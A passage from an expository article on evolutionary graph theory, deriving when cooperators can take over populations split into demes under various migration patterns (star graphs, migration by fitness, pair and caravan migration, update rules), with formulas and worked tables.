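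Two probabilities determine what happens. While cooperators hold the centre, either they convert another leaf or a defector leaf converts the centre. The number of defector leaves affects both rates equally and cancels, so the chance that cooperators gain a leaf first is

p = 1/(1 + αg).

While defectors hold the centre, either it converts a cooperator leaf or a cooperator leaf converts it. The chance that cooperators lose a leaf first is

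q = g/(α + g).

Suppose cooperators hold the centre and some of the leaves. Each further leaf raises their chance of taking over by some increment, and each increment is the previous one times

x = q/p = g(1 + αg)/(α + g).

On the star, x has the role that g has on a circulation. Solving the recurrence as before, Marrec and colleagues obtained the chance of taking over from the centre alone,

Phi_centre = (1 - g²)/[1 + αg - g(α + g)x^(M-1)],

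and from a single leaf,

Phi_leaf = [α(1 + αg)/(α + g)] × Phi_centre.

Averaging over the M possible starting demes gives

Phi_C = [Phi_centre + (M - 1) Phi_leaf]/M.

The factor x shows how the asymmetry changes the strength of selection. It equals g at α = 1, approaches g² when α is very large and approaches 1 when α is very small.

When α is large, the centre switches type many times before any leaf does. The type that takes over demes more easily holds the centre for more of the time and also converts more leaves while it is there. Its advantage therefore applies twice, so g becomes g². When α is small, the centre almost always overwrites the leaves before any leaf can convert it. The type that starts in the centre then nearly always wins, however easily it takes over demes, so selection has little effect.

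An *amplifier* of selection raises the fixation probability of advantageous mutants and lowers that of disadvantageous ones, relative to a well-mixed population of the same size. A *suppressor* does the opposite. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) applies these definitions to graphs of single individuals, where the star can amplify or suppress selection depending on the rule for births and deaths. With demes, the outcome depends on α, which experimenters can set or measure, according to Marrec and colleagues. They found that the star is a suppressor when α is below 1 and an amplifier when α is between 1 and M - 1.

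When α exceeds M - 1, the star still amplifies selection on mutants with very small effects but suppresses it for mutants with a larger advantage. Migrants from the leaves replace the centre's population so quickly that a mutant type that starts there is usually lost, however fit it is. In the limit of large α, even an extremely fit type that occupies one random deme takes over the whole population with probability only (M - 1)/M, whereas it would be almost certain to do so if every deme were linked to every other.

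### Cooperators have a constant disadvantage

The donation game enters all these formulas only through rho_C and rho_D, so a cooperator matches a harmful mutant of constant fitness on every graph, as it does in a single deme. When selection is weak, the mutant's disadvantage is w[c + b/(N - 1)]. In the six-deme example, a cooperator does exactly as well as a mutant that is always 18 percent less fit than the residents, and any pattern of links that helps the cooperator helps that mutant equally.

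Moawad and colleagues trace this to a separation of scales, in which individuals cooperate within demes and the links matter only between demes. When they repeated a standard calculation for graphs in which every node has k neighbours, the result did not depend on k. A migrant's success depends on the individuals in the deme it enters, not on those in neighbouring demes.

A star affects cooperators as it affects harmful mutants, so an amplifying star lowers their chance of fixation and a suppressing star raises it. The next table gives the formulas' results for the six-deme example with its demes linked as a star. Its last column is the average Phi multiplied by rho_C = 0.181.

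| α | Phi from the centre | Phi from a leaf | Average Phi | One cooperator's chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.0042 |
| 1/4 | 0.202 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.0114 |
| 1/100 | 0.915 | 0.005 | 0.157 | 0.0283 |
| Limit as α → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.0301 |
| Neutral mutant, any α | varies | varies | 0.167 | 0.0417 |

At α = 1/4 a cooperator's chance of fixation is 2.7 times its value on a circulation and higher than the 0.0085 it would have if all 24 individuals formed one well-mixed group, but still only about a quarter of the neutral chance. As α falls further, the average Phi approaches the neutral 1/6, but the chance of fixation rises only to rho_C/M = 0.0301, about 72 percent of the neutral 1/24. This is because the star can remove selection between demes, but not the selection against cooperators within their first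 deme.

On the star with α = 1/100, a lone defector is still about twice as likely to take over as a lone cooperator, compared with 37 times as likely on fully linked demes.

Under weak selection, the formula for the star simplifies to

Phi_C ≈ (1/M)(1 - h w[b + c(N - 1)]),

h = α(M - 1)[α(M - 2) + 2] / ((α + 1)[α(M - 1) + 1]).

The payoffs b and c appear in the bracket, while the graph enters separately through h, which depends only on the number of demes and the asymmetry. For six demes, h is 2.5 on a circulation, 1.33 at α = 1/4 and 3.43 at α = 4. Because h is always positive, selection never favours cooperators.

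Moawad and colleagues simulated a star of five demes, using the same deme size and payoffs as on their lattice and setting α to 1/4, 1 or 4. Cooperators took over most often at 1/4 and least often at 4, as the formula predicts. For mutants of constant fitness, Marrec and colleagues had already found very good agreement between the formula and simulations that started with one mutant deme of about 90 individuals.

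A line of demes can also suppress selection. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* derives the fixation probability on a line where the migration rates to the left and right differ. Any difference suppresses selection, and a larger one suppresses it more, whichever direction has the higher rate. If nearly all migration runs one way, the type in the deme furthest upstream usually takes over, as the type in the centre does on a star with small α.

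### Why no graph of this kind can do better

The same upper limit applies to every pattern of links. We can show this by comparing two populations on the same graph. In one, cooperators occupy a single deme and defectors occupy the rest, while in the other, a neutral mutant occupies that same deme. Because migration does not depend on who lives in a deme, we can let the same migrants move along the same links at the same times in both populations.

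Suppose that whenever a migrant arrives in a deme of the other type, the same random number between 0 and 1 decides the outcome in both the cooperator-defector population and the neutral one. The migrant's descendants take over the deme if the number is below rho_C for a cooperator, rho_D for a defector, or 1/N for anyone in the neutral population. Since rho_C < 1/N < rho_D, cooperators take over a deme only when neutral mutants would have, and defectors win a deme back whenever neutral residents would have. Every deme that cooperators hold is therefore one that mutants hold in the neutral population, so cooperators can win all M demes only if the neutral mutants do.

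From any starting deme, cooperators therefore have at most the neutral chance of taking over the population. The neutral chances for the M possible starting demes add up to 1, so their average is 1/M and the average Phi_C is at most 1/M. Since rho_C is below 1/N, a cooperator that arises in a random deme has less than the neutral chance, 1/(MN), of taking over. By the same argument in reverse, a lone defector's chance is above 1/(MN), so cooperators fail both tests on every graph. A larger benefit b hurts cooperators further, because it widens the gap between rho_C and rho_D.

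This argument, called a coupling, adapts one from Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2013). *Absorption Time of the Moran Process* proved that on any directed graph of single individuals, raising a mutant's fitness never lowers its chance of fixation. That case was harder because individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, so an extra mutant makes everyone else less likely to reproduce next. Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues solved this by giving each individual an independent clock. The problem does not arise in the deme model because migrants leave at the same rate whatever their type.

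The argument depends on the assumption about migration. If cooperator demes sent out more migrants than defector demes, the two populations could not share the same migrants.

### Starting in a favoured deme

The ceiling of 1/(MN) applies to a mutant that arises in a random deme, which is a natural assumption here because individuals divide at the same rate in every deme. A cooperator that arises in the centre of a suppressing star can exceed this ceiling. At α = 1/100, its chance of taking over all six demes is 0.181 × 0.915 ≈ 0.165, about four times the ceiling of 1/24.

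The advantage comes from the location. For a neutral mutant, a leaf is worth α times as much as the centre, so a neutral mutant that has filled the centre deme takes over the population with probability 1/(1 + α(M - 1)). At α = 1/100 this is 0.952. A single neutral mutant that arises in the centre takes over with probability 0.238, and a lone defector among cooperators with probability 0.321. A cooperator that starts there still does worse than either. *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* (2013) shows that in graphs of single individuals, a neutral type's chance of taking over from a set of nodes is the sum of its chances from each node, so each location can be given a fixed value before selection is considered. A fair test of cooperation compares a cooperator with a neutral mutant that starts at the same location.

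Demes can also differ in size or environment. In *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations*, Yagoobi and Traulsen (2021) found that two patches of unequal size suppress selection when migration is low. One would expect this if all individuals are equally likely to migrate, because the larger patch then sends out more migrants than it receives.

Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations*, let a mutant's advantage vary from deme to deme. Under rare migration, demes where the advantage is large enough become refuges for the mutants, which can turn a suppressor into an amplifier. Cooperators in the donation game have no such refuge, because they are at a disadvantage in every deme even if b and c vary between demes. The coupling argument still applies because rho_C < 1/N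 < rho_D in every deme.

### Where fixation completes

Graphs with the same fixation probability can differ in how mutants take over. In *Fixation location in structured populations*, Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026) asked where the last resident is just before it disappears. They studied graphs with one individual per node, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a neighbour of its parent. Mutants had a constant fitness r ≥ 1 relative to residents.

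The results also apply to demes if every deme has the same total outflow. Marrec and colleagues showed that successful migrations between demes then follow the same probabilities as replacements in that model, with the takeover probability in place of fitness. In the six-deme example, defectors spreading through cooperator demes correspond to mutants with r = g ≈ 1.82.

The last resident tends to be at a node that receives few offspring. It is always at an end of a path or a leaf of a star. A leaf can turn mutant only when the centre of the star is mutant, so a resident centre always has at least one resident leaf. The same reasoning holds for a star of demes at any α, so when defectors take over a star, the last cooperator deme is a leaf. In a model of the Charles River basin's river network, the last resident was almost always at a headwater.

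The strength of selection also affects where the last resident disappears. On a large one-way cycle, mutants form a single block that gains nodes at the front and loses them at the back. If r = 3, the front advances three nodes for every one lost at the back, so it has gone about one and a half times around when the block fills the cycle. The last resident is then roughly opposite the point where the mutant arose. On a fully linked graph, every node other than the mutant's starting point is equally likely to hold the last resident. Both graphs are circulations with identical fixation probabilities, but an observer who knew where the mutants had started could tell the graphs apart by where the last residents disappeared.

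Brewster and colleagues leave open how the location changes when fitness depends on the types of nearby individuals, as it does in a game. This dependence adds no complication for demes under rare migration and soft selection, because the game enters only through g. Brewster and colleagues' results do not cover cooperators taking over from defectors, which corresponds to r below 1.

Circulations can also differ in how long a takeover lasts. On fully linked graphs and cycles, mutants with fitness r and 1/r that take over need the same time on average. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (2026) shows that this symmetry fails on all other graphs. It therefore fails on the periodic lattice, even though the lattice has the same fixation probabilities as the cycle.

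## Can cooperators win when individuals migrate alone?

In the cases so far, every deme sends out migrants at the same rate regardless of who lives in it, and cooperators fail both tests on every pattern of links. But members of an all-cooperator deme have higher fitness than members of an all-defector deme, so they may produce more migrants. If migrants leave in proportion to fitness, cooperators in the donation game do better than before, but only as well as they would in a single well-mixed population, where defectors have the advantage. Cooperators can win if contributing also benefits the contributor, if payoffs affect competition within demes less than they affect migration, if fit residents keep migrants out, or if partners meet repeatedly.

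### How many extra migrants cooperators need

The head-to-head test compares rho_C × Phi_C, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population, with rho_D × Phi_D, a lone defector's. On fully linked demes or any other circulation graph, Phi_D has the same formula as Phi_C with 1/g in place of g, so Phi_D = g^(M-1) × Phi_C. Substituting g = (mu_D rho_D)/(mu_C rho_C) gives

(rho_C Phi_C)/(rho_D Phi_D) = (mu_C/mu_D)^(M-1) × (rho_C/rho_D)^M.

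Cooperators pass the test if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns that into the central condition,

(M - 1) ln(mu_C/mu_D) > M ln(rho_D/rho_C).

The left side measures how many more migrants cooperative demes send out than defector demes, and the right side measures how much worse a lone cooperator does than a lone defector in a contest for a deme. To take over the population, cooperators have to win a contest in each of the M demes. A mutation starts the first contest and migrants start the other M - 1, so the extra migrants help M - 1 times, while the disadvantage within demes counts M times.

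In the six-deme example ln(rho_D/rho_C) is 0.6, so all-cooperator demes would have to send out exp(0.72) ≈ 2.05 times as many migrants as all-defector demes. This ratio would be 3.3 with two demes of four and 1.83 with 100 demes.

In the donation game under weak selection, the same condition also determines the result of the neutral test. Selection raises the fixation probability of either cooperators or defectors above 1/(MN) and lowers the other's below it by the same amount, so one type passes both tests and the other fails both.

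### When all demes send equally

If mu_C = mu_D, the left side of the condition is zero. The logarithm of the cooperator's chance divided by the defector's is then

-wM[b + c(N - 1)],

which is negative for any positive b and c.

Moawad and colleagues analysed the case in which individuals migrate alone. They stress that cooperators fail here because of the separation of scales, not because each node holds many individuals. When each node holds one individual, neighbours play the game with one another and compete for one another's places, so payoffs affect who spreads along the links.

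They also studied cooperation in Abbara and Bitbol's model of repeated growth and sampling. In this model, an all-cooperator deme grows larger than an all-defector deme, but the migration probabilities do not depend on deme size, so the extra growth produces no extra migrants.

### When migrants leave in proportion to fitness

Under hard selection, fitter demes send out more migrants, for instance because each new offspring has the same small chance of landing in another deme. With exponential fitness, members of an all-cooperator deme have fitness exp(w(b - c)) and members of an all-defector deme have fitness 1, so ln(mu_C/mu_D) = w(b - c). The logarithm of the ratio of the two fixation probabilities becomes

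w(M - 1)(b - c) - wM[b + c(N - 1)] = -w[b + c(MN - 1)].

In a single deme of N individuals, the corresponding quantity is -w[b + c(N - 1)]. Replacing N by MN gives exactly the result above, so by the head-to-head test six demes of four are equivalent to one well-mixed group of 24. *Modes of migration and multilevel selection in evolutionary multiplayer games* (Pichugin, Gokhale and colleagues, 2015) derives this result for multiplayer games. It generalises the finding in *Evolutionary games in deme structured, finite populations* (Hauert and Imhof, 2012) that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cannot evolve in this way when individuals migrate alone.

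| Population of 24 | One cooperator's chance | One defector's chance | Defector/cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six demes, equal sending | 0.0042 | 0.153 | 37 |
| Six demes, sending by fitness | 0.0089 | 0.119 | 13.5 |
| One well-mixed group | 0.0085 | 0.114 | 13.5 |
| Neutral mutant, any structure | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | 1 |

Choosing migrants by fitness doubles the cooperator's chance of fixation, but only to about a fifth of the neutral value. The separate probabilities differ slightly between the last two populations but agree to first order under weak selection.

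A larger benefit b does not help cooperators here. It raises the number of migrants that cooperative demes send out, but it also widens the defectors' lead in every contest. These effects cancel exactly in the ratio of backward to forward steps, leaving g = exp(wcN). The benefit therefore does not affect the spread from one deme to the others, only the first deme, where it hurts the cooperator. With b = 10 instead of 3, cooperative demes would send out 2.5 times as many migrants as defecting demes, but they would need to send 4.8 times as many to offset the defectors' lead. Peter Taylor found a similar cancellation in 1992 for populations in which offspring tend to stay near their parents.

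All demes keep the same size in this calculation. Cooperation can be favoured if cooperative demes instead grow larger before all demes merge and new ones form, as Ribière, Abbara and Bitbol (2026) found in *Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics*.

### Why changing the payoff scale does not help

The exponential link between payoff and fitness is a convenience. Pichugin and colleagues prove that the failure does not depend on it in any game of *strong altruism*, in which switching from defecting to cooperating always lowers an individual's own payoff.

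Let f_C(i) and f_D(i) be the fitness of a cooperator and a defector in a deme with i cooperators. The proof assumes only that higher payoffs mean higher fitness, that fitness governs both competition within demes and the number of migrants sent out, and that an all-cooperator deme is fitter than an all-defector deme.

1. Within a deme, rho_C/rho_D is the product of f_C(i)/f_D(i) over all mixed compositions, from i = 1 to i = N - 1.
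2. The ratio of sending rates, mu_C/mu_D, is f_C(N)/f_D(0).
3. Let A be the product of these two ratios. Its numerator contains f_C(1) up to f_C(N), and its denominator contains f_D(0) up to f_D(N - 1).
4. Pair each f_C(i) with f_D(i - 1), so that A is the product of f_C(i)/f_D(i - 1) from i = 1 to i = N. Each factor compares cooperating with defecting for an individual who has i - 1 cooperators among its deme-mates. Under strong altruism, cooperating is worse, so every factor is below 1 and so is A.
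5. The cooperator's chance of taking over the population, divided by the defector's, is [f_D(0)/f_C(N)] × A^M. The first factor is also below 1, so the whole ratio is below 1.

The pairing is easy to check in the six-deme example.

| Cooperators among the other three | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | -1 |
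| 3 | 2 | 3 | -1 |

The differences add up to -4 in each deme and -24 across all six. Subtracting 2, the payoff difference between an all-cooperator and an all-defector deme, gives -26, and multiplying by w = 0.1 gives -2.6, as before. Dividing the group into demes makes no difference because a single group of 24 also has 24 such comparisons, in each of which the cooperator's payoff is 1 lower, and the final subtraction is again 2.

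The same steps show that cooperators also fail the neutral test. Since A = 1/g, g is above 1 and Phi_C is below 1/M. A cooperator is less fit than a defector in every mixed deme, so rho_C is below 1/N, and the product of Phi_C and rho_C is below 1/(MN).

The proof covers games in which contributions reinforce one another. In one of Pichugin and colleagues' examples, cooperators pay a cost of 1 to produce a good that only the other group members share, and each extra contribution is worth 35 percent more than the one before. With six groups of four, w = 0.1 and a first contribution worth 3, a lone defector is 15 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator, compared with 13.5 times without the reinforcement. The reinforcement only helps defectors because the extra value never goes to the contributor.

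### Public goods that return a share to the giver

In many public goods games, the contributor receives part of what it produces. Suppose a contribution costs c and yields goods worth b, shared equally among all N members of the deme. A contributor then gets b/N back from its own contribution. Defectors in the same deme earn c more than contributors, because they receive the same share without bearing the cost.

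If migrants leave in proportion to fitness, ln(mu_C/mu_D) is again w(b - c), but ln(rho_D/rho_C) is now only wc(N - 1), because a contribution no longer gives defectors a larger share than the contributor. The central condition becomes

b/c > (MN - 1)/(M - 1).

For six demes of four, the threshold is 23/5 = 4.6. At b = 5 and c = 1, a single cooperator takes over the population with probability 0.045, compared with 0.037 for a single defector and 0.042 for a neutral mutant. In one well-mixed group, a single cooperator would be less likely to take over than a single defector however large b was, because cooperators always earn c less than defectors.

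However, a contributor gains from its own contribution whenever b/N is greater than c, so contributing is a sacrifice only if b/c is below N. The threshold for cooperators to win is always above N. For demes of four, it is 7 with two demes, 4.6 with six and 4.03 with 100. So when cooperators win this game, contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, but it raises the payoffs of others in its group even more. Theorists call this *weak altruism*.

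Pichugin and colleagues conclude that selection between groups can favour weak altruism even when individuals do not coordinate their movements. They think this matters for the origin of multicellular life, since the earliest clusters of cells probably could not act as units. Under the formula, however, individuals migrating alone can spread a trait that benefits its bearer and benefits its neighbours more, but not one that leaves its bearer worse off on balance.

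When contributions reinforce one another, an individual may lose by contributing if few others do so and gain if many do. The pairing argument then gives a more general rule. For each possible number of cooperators among the other N - 1 members, from none to all of them, take the change in an individual's own payoff when it switches to cooperating. With exponential fitness and sending by fitness, cooperators pass the head-to-head test if these N changes add up to more than

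(payoff in an all-cooperator deme - payoff in an all-defector deme)/M.

With many demes, the sum only has to be positive, which means that cooperating has to be beneficial on average for an individual who considers every possible number of cooperating deme-mates equally likely.

In Pichugin and colleagues' self-returning game with 35 percent reinforcement, the threshold for b/c in six groups of four is about 2.8 instead of 4.6, where b is now the value of the first contribution. Near this threshold, the first and second contributors lose by contributing, but the third and fourth together gain more than the first two lose.

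### Weaker competition within demes

The proof that cooperators fail assumes that the same fitness values determine both who wins within a deme and how many migrants the deme sends out. Hauert and Imhof allow a wide range of rules for competition within demes, while individuals migrate in proportion to fitness. They find that if competition within demes is weak enough, selection favours whichever type earns more in a deme made up entirely of its own type. In the donation game, that type is the cooperator.

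Imitation by pairwise comparison can separate the two kinds of competition. A random individual compares its payoff with that of a random deme-mate and is more likely to copy the deme-mate if the deme-mate earned more. In a common version, the chance of copying is

1/(1 + exp(-s × payoff difference)),

where s measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. The odds of losing a cooperator against gaining one are then exp(s[c + b/(N - 1)]), the same expression as in the Moran process with s in place of w. If w still determines how payoffs affect migration, the central condition becomes

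w(M - 1)(b - c) > sM[b + c(N - 1)].

In the six-deme example, cooperators win if s is less than 10/36 (about 28 percent) of w. At w = 0.1 and s = 0.02, a lone cooperator is 1.3 times as likely to take over as a lone defector. If s equals w, the condition fails for every b and c, which agrees with the earlier results. However large the benefit, s must be less than (M - 1)/M times w.

This exception does apply to strong altruism, since cooperating still lowers the cooperator's own payoff in every deme. Pichugin and colleagues point out that it is possible because payoffs directly determine the number of migrants, while competition within a deme depends on differences between individual payoffs. The exception requires a population in which payoffs strongly affect emigration but have little influence on which behaviour people copy from their neighbours. It disappears if payoffs affect both equally.

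### When fit residents keep outsiders out

Under some update rules, a deme's fitness also protects it from migrants. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) studies individuals who each have a home place on a network and sometimes visit neighbouring places. If the home has d neighbouring places, an individual is at home with probability h/(h + d) and at each neighbouring place with probability 1/(h + d), where h measures its attachment to home. Individuals in the same place play a game, and the more time two individuals spend together, the more likely one is to replace the other.

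Each place is home to a community of N individuals. When h is very large, visits are so rare that each community becomes all one type before the next replacement from outside. The model then has the same two stages as demes under rare migration. The network's shape makes no difference as long as it is connected, because the time two individuals spend together is the same for both, which balances the links between communities as in a circulation graph.

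Pires and Broom compare six update rules. Under the Bd rule, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces someone it spends time with. An outsider's chance of entering a community depends on its own fitness but not on the residents' fitness, so the condition is the same as for sending by fitness, and cooperators in the donation game never win. Three of the other rules give the same result.

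Under the dB rule, a random individual dies and the others compete to fill the vacancy according to their fitness, again weighted by the time they spent with the one who died. This changes both sides of the central condition.

- Between communities, residents compete with outsiders for each vacancy. A cooperator who competes for a place among defectors has fitness exp(w(b - c)) relative to theirs. A defector who competes for a place among cooperators has relative fitness exp(-w(b - c)). The ratio of these chances is exp(2w(b - c)), so the fitness of an all-cooperator community counts twice, once when its members enter other communities and once when they fill vacancies at home.
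- Within a community, selection is weaker because the individual who died does not compete for its own place. Under weak selection the disadvantage of cooperators shrinks by the factor (N - 2)/(N - 1). In a community of two it vanishes, because the survivor fills the vacancy whatever its fitness.

With these two changes the condition under weak selection is

2(M - 1)(b - c) > M × [(N - 2)/(N - 1)] × [b + c(N - 1)],

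which rearranges to

b/c > (N - 1)(MN - 2)/(MN - 2N + 2).

As the number of communities grows, the threshold approaches N - 1. For six communities of four it is 3.67, so cooperators in the six-deme example would still lose at b/c = 3 but would win at b/c = 4. With two communities of four, b/c would have to exceed 9. Any number of communities from two upwards can support cooperation if the benefit is large enough. The sixth rule, which picks the parent at random and the individual to be replaced based on low fitness, gives the same thresholds.

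Pires and Broom also derive thresholds for other games, which the next table shows for many communities of four under weak selection. In the snowdrift game, one cooperator is enough to provide every member with a benefit b, and the cooperators split the cost c.

| Game | Threshold for b/c, Bd rule | Threshold for b/c, dB rule |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game: only others benefit | none; cooperators never win | N - 1 = 3 |
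| Public good shared with the giver | N = 4 | N/2 = 2 |
| Snowdrift game | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 | 0.86 |

The thresholds under the Bd rule agree with the general rule from the pairing argument. In the snowdrift game, for instance, a lone volunteer gains b - c, but an individual who joins one, two or three other cooperators loses c/2, c/3 or c/4. These changes have a positive sum if b/c is above 2.08.

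The dB rule allows cooperators to win games in which cooperating leaves the cooperator worse off. When a public good returns a share to the giver, contributing lowers the individual's payoff if b/c is below 4, but cooperators win when b/c is 2 or more. When producing the good requires a minimum number of cooperators, Pires and Broom find that cooperation never evolves in communities smaller than that minimum.

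These results depend on whether a migrant has to compete with residents for its place. In the model of Moawad and colleagues, a migrant enters its new deme regardless of how fit the residents are, so competition for places does not protect cooperative demes. The dB rule suits territorial animals or plants, for instance, if a newcomer can settle only in a gap that residents' offspring also try to fill. It would not suit bacteria that flow from one compartment to another.

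### Repeated games and risk dominance

In the donation game, defecting is better against every partner. Repeating the game with the same partner can change this, because players can respond to their partner's earlier moves. One strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If a pair plays L rounds on average, the total payoffs for tit-for-tat and a strategy that always defects are as follows.

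| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | L(b - c) | -c |
| **Always defect** | b | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses c in its first round with a defector and nothing afterwards. With enough rounds this is a coordination game, and in a large well-mixed population tit-for-tat spreads once its share exceeds c/[(L - 1)(b - c)].

Under weak selection, tit-for-tat passes the neutral test there if this threshold is below one third, a condition that theorists call the one-third law. It requires

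L > (b + 2c)/(b - c),

or more than 2.5 rounds on average when b = 3 and c = 1.

Under rare migration and soft selection, a strategy that already holds one large deme instead has to be risk-dominant, or in other words earn more than its rival against an even mix of the two. Lessard notes that this is easier to satisfy than the one-third law in games such as this one. For tit-for-tat it requires

L > (b + c)/(b - c),

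or more than 2 rounds when b = 3 and c = 1.

Spread between demes depends on the ratio of fixation probabilities rho_C/rho_D, where the cooperators play tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players do poorly when they are rare among defectors because they seldom meet each other. But a lone defector among tit-for-tat players also does poorly, which protects the demes that tit-for-tat has already taken over. The ratio gives equal weight to both situations, whereas the fixation probability of a single mutant in a well-mixed population depends more on the early stage, when the mutant type is rare.

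The one-third law still governs the contest in the first deme. Combining the two stages for a single mutant in M large demes, under weak selection, the threshold share of tit-for-tat has to be below

(3M - 1)/(6M).

The threshold is 1/3 for one deme and 0.47 for six, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of demes grows. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat therefore needs 2.06 rounds on average in six large demes, compared with 2.5 in one. The head-to-head test already requires risk dominance in a single large population, so the two tests converge as the number of demes grows.

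Lessard finds that the advantage fades as migration increases when there are many demes. The threshold share falls from 1/2 when migrants are very rare to 1/3 when they are common. At an average of one migrant per deme per generation, his approximation for large demes gives 5/12, which corresponds to 2.2 rounds.

In small demes, tit-for-tat players meet too few of their own kind, and the number of rounds they need depends on whether fitness affects migration. With exponential fitness and equal sending, tit-for-tat passes the head-to-head test if

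L > [(b + c)/(b - c)] × N/(N - 2).

For demes of four with b = 3 and c = 1, this requires more than 4 rounds. It is impossible in demes of two, because a tit-for-tat player and a defector who share a deme play only each other. If migrants leave in proportion to fitness, MN replaces N in the formula, and the threshold for six demes of four falls to 2.18 rounds, the same as for a well-mixed group of 24.

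## Which forms of movement between demes let cooperators win?

Cooperators in the donation game lose when individuals migrate alone in proportion to fitness, because a lone migrant must compete against the residents of every deme it enters. They can win if migrants arrive in groups, or if a whole deme splits and one half replaces another deme. They can also win if they emigrate more readily than defectors do, but then a larger benefit b makes winning harder.

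A mutation starts the contest in the first deme, so that contest always begins with a single individual. The other M - 1 contests begin with whatever arrives. Let T_C be the chance that arriving cooperators take over an all-defector deme, and T_D the chance that arriving defectors take over an all-cooperator deme. The central condition for the head-to-head test then becomes

(M - 1)[ln(mu_C/mu_D) - ln(T_D/T_C)] > ln(rho_D/rho_C).

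In the six-deme example, with migrants leaving in proportion to fitness, the right side is 0.6 and ln(mu_C/mu_D) is 0.2, so each of the five later demes must contribute more than 0.12 to the left side. With lone migrants, T_C and T_D equal rho_C and rho_D, and each later deme contributes 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4.

### Migrants that travel together

Pichugin and colleagues worked out what happens if two migrants leave together and replace two members of the destination deme. The chance of taking over a deme is the sum of the increments in the single-deme derivation, each of which is r times the one before. Two cooperators have the first two increments, rho_C(1 + r), and two defectors have the last two, rho_C(r^(N-2) + r^(N-1)). Dividing the second sum by the first gives

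T_D/T_C = r^(N-2).

For lone migrants the ratio is r^(N-1), so a second migrant removes one biased step. In a deme of four, a pair of migrants starts at two against two. A pair of cooperators takes over with probability 0.401 and a pair of defectors with probability 0.599, compared with 0.181 and 0.329 for lone migrants.

Substituting this ratio, with ln r = w[c + b/(N - 1)], into the condition and dividing by w gives

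b(M - N)/(N - 1) > cM(N - 1).

If M is greater than N, cooperators win when

b/c > M(N - 1)²/(M - N).

For six demes of four, the threshold is 6 × 9/2 = 27. If M is N or less, the left side is zero or negative and cooperators lose at every b. In each later deme, an extra unit of benefit adds 1 to the sending advantage and (N - 2)/(N - 1) to the disadvantage in the contest, a net gain of 1/(N - 1) for cooperators. In the first deme, it gives them a net loss of 1. The gains across the M - 1 later demes total (M - 1)/(N - 1), which exceeds that loss only if M is greater than N.

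Even with very many demes, the threshold for pairs only falls to (N - 1)², which is 9 for demes of four and 81 for demes of ten, because the second migrant removes just one step and many remain in a large deme.

Larger groups of migrants remove more steps. If j migrants arrive together, T_D/T_C is r^(N-j), and the same algebra gives the thresholds in the next table. The middle columns show the chance that a single mutant takes over all 24 individuals when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1. A neutral mutant's chance is 0.042.

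| Migrants arriving together | One cooperator's chance | One defector's chance | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.119 | none; cooperators never win |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.085 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 5.6 |
| 4 (the whole deme) | 0.047 | 0.031 | 2 |

With three migrants and b = 3, the sending advantage of cooperative demes exactly offsets the single remaining step. Spread between demes is then neutral, but cooperators still lose because of the first deme.

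The requirements for pairs are stricter when contributions reinforce one another. Suppose each extra contribution is worth 35 percent more than the one before. When b is large, the net gain in each later deme is roughly the value of the first contribution, which is the smallest, while defectors in the first deme exploit the full series. Pichugin and colleagues find that in demes of four, M has to exceed 1 + (1 + 1.35 + 1.35²) ≈ 5.2, so cooperators need at least six demes, compared with five if contributions add up.

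### Caravans

Migrants can help one another without arriving at the same time. Pichugin and colleagues describe caravan migration, in which another migrant follows each one to the same destination with probability p, as when an ant lays a chemical trail. Each contest with the residents ends before the next follower arrives, and all the followers arrive before any migrant from elsewhere. A caravan therefore gives its home deme repeated attempts to take over the destination, each by a lone migrant.

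The chance that a caravan has exactly j members is p^(j-1)(1 - p). Summing over all lengths, the chance that at least one member succeeds is

T_C = rho_C/[1 - p(1 - rho_C)],

with the same formula for defectors. As p approaches 1, both T_C and T_D approach 1. Repeated attempts eventually succeed for either type, so the defectors' advantage in the inner contest disappears and only the number of caravans sent matters. The condition becomes

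(M - 1)(b - c) > b + c(N - 1),

which rearranges to

b/c > 1 + N/(M - 2).

With six demes of four individuals, the threshold is 2, the same as when an entire deme arrives together. At b = 3, a single cooperator takes over the population with probability 0.047, compared with 0.031 for a single defector, so cooperators pass both tests.

This result needs long caravans. A lone cooperator succeeds in fewer than one in five attempts, and success is nearly certain only after many more than five have arrived, one after another. In the six-deme example with b = 3, the formula for T_C gives the following.

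| Probability of a follower, p | Average caravan length | T_C | T_D | Contribution of each later deme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.181 | 0.329 | -0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.306 | 0.495 | -0.28 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.688 | 0.831 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.18 |

The contribution has to exceed 0.12, so caravans that average ten migrants are too small. Cooperators start to win when p is above about 0.964, which means an average of 28 migrants per caravan.

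Reinforcing contributions help here, unlike in pair migration. With 35 percent reinforcement, the threshold for b, the value of the first contribution, falls from 2 to about 1.4 for six demes of four. Defectors exploit the extra value only in the first deme, but it lets cooperators send more caravans at every later stage.

### Demes that split in two

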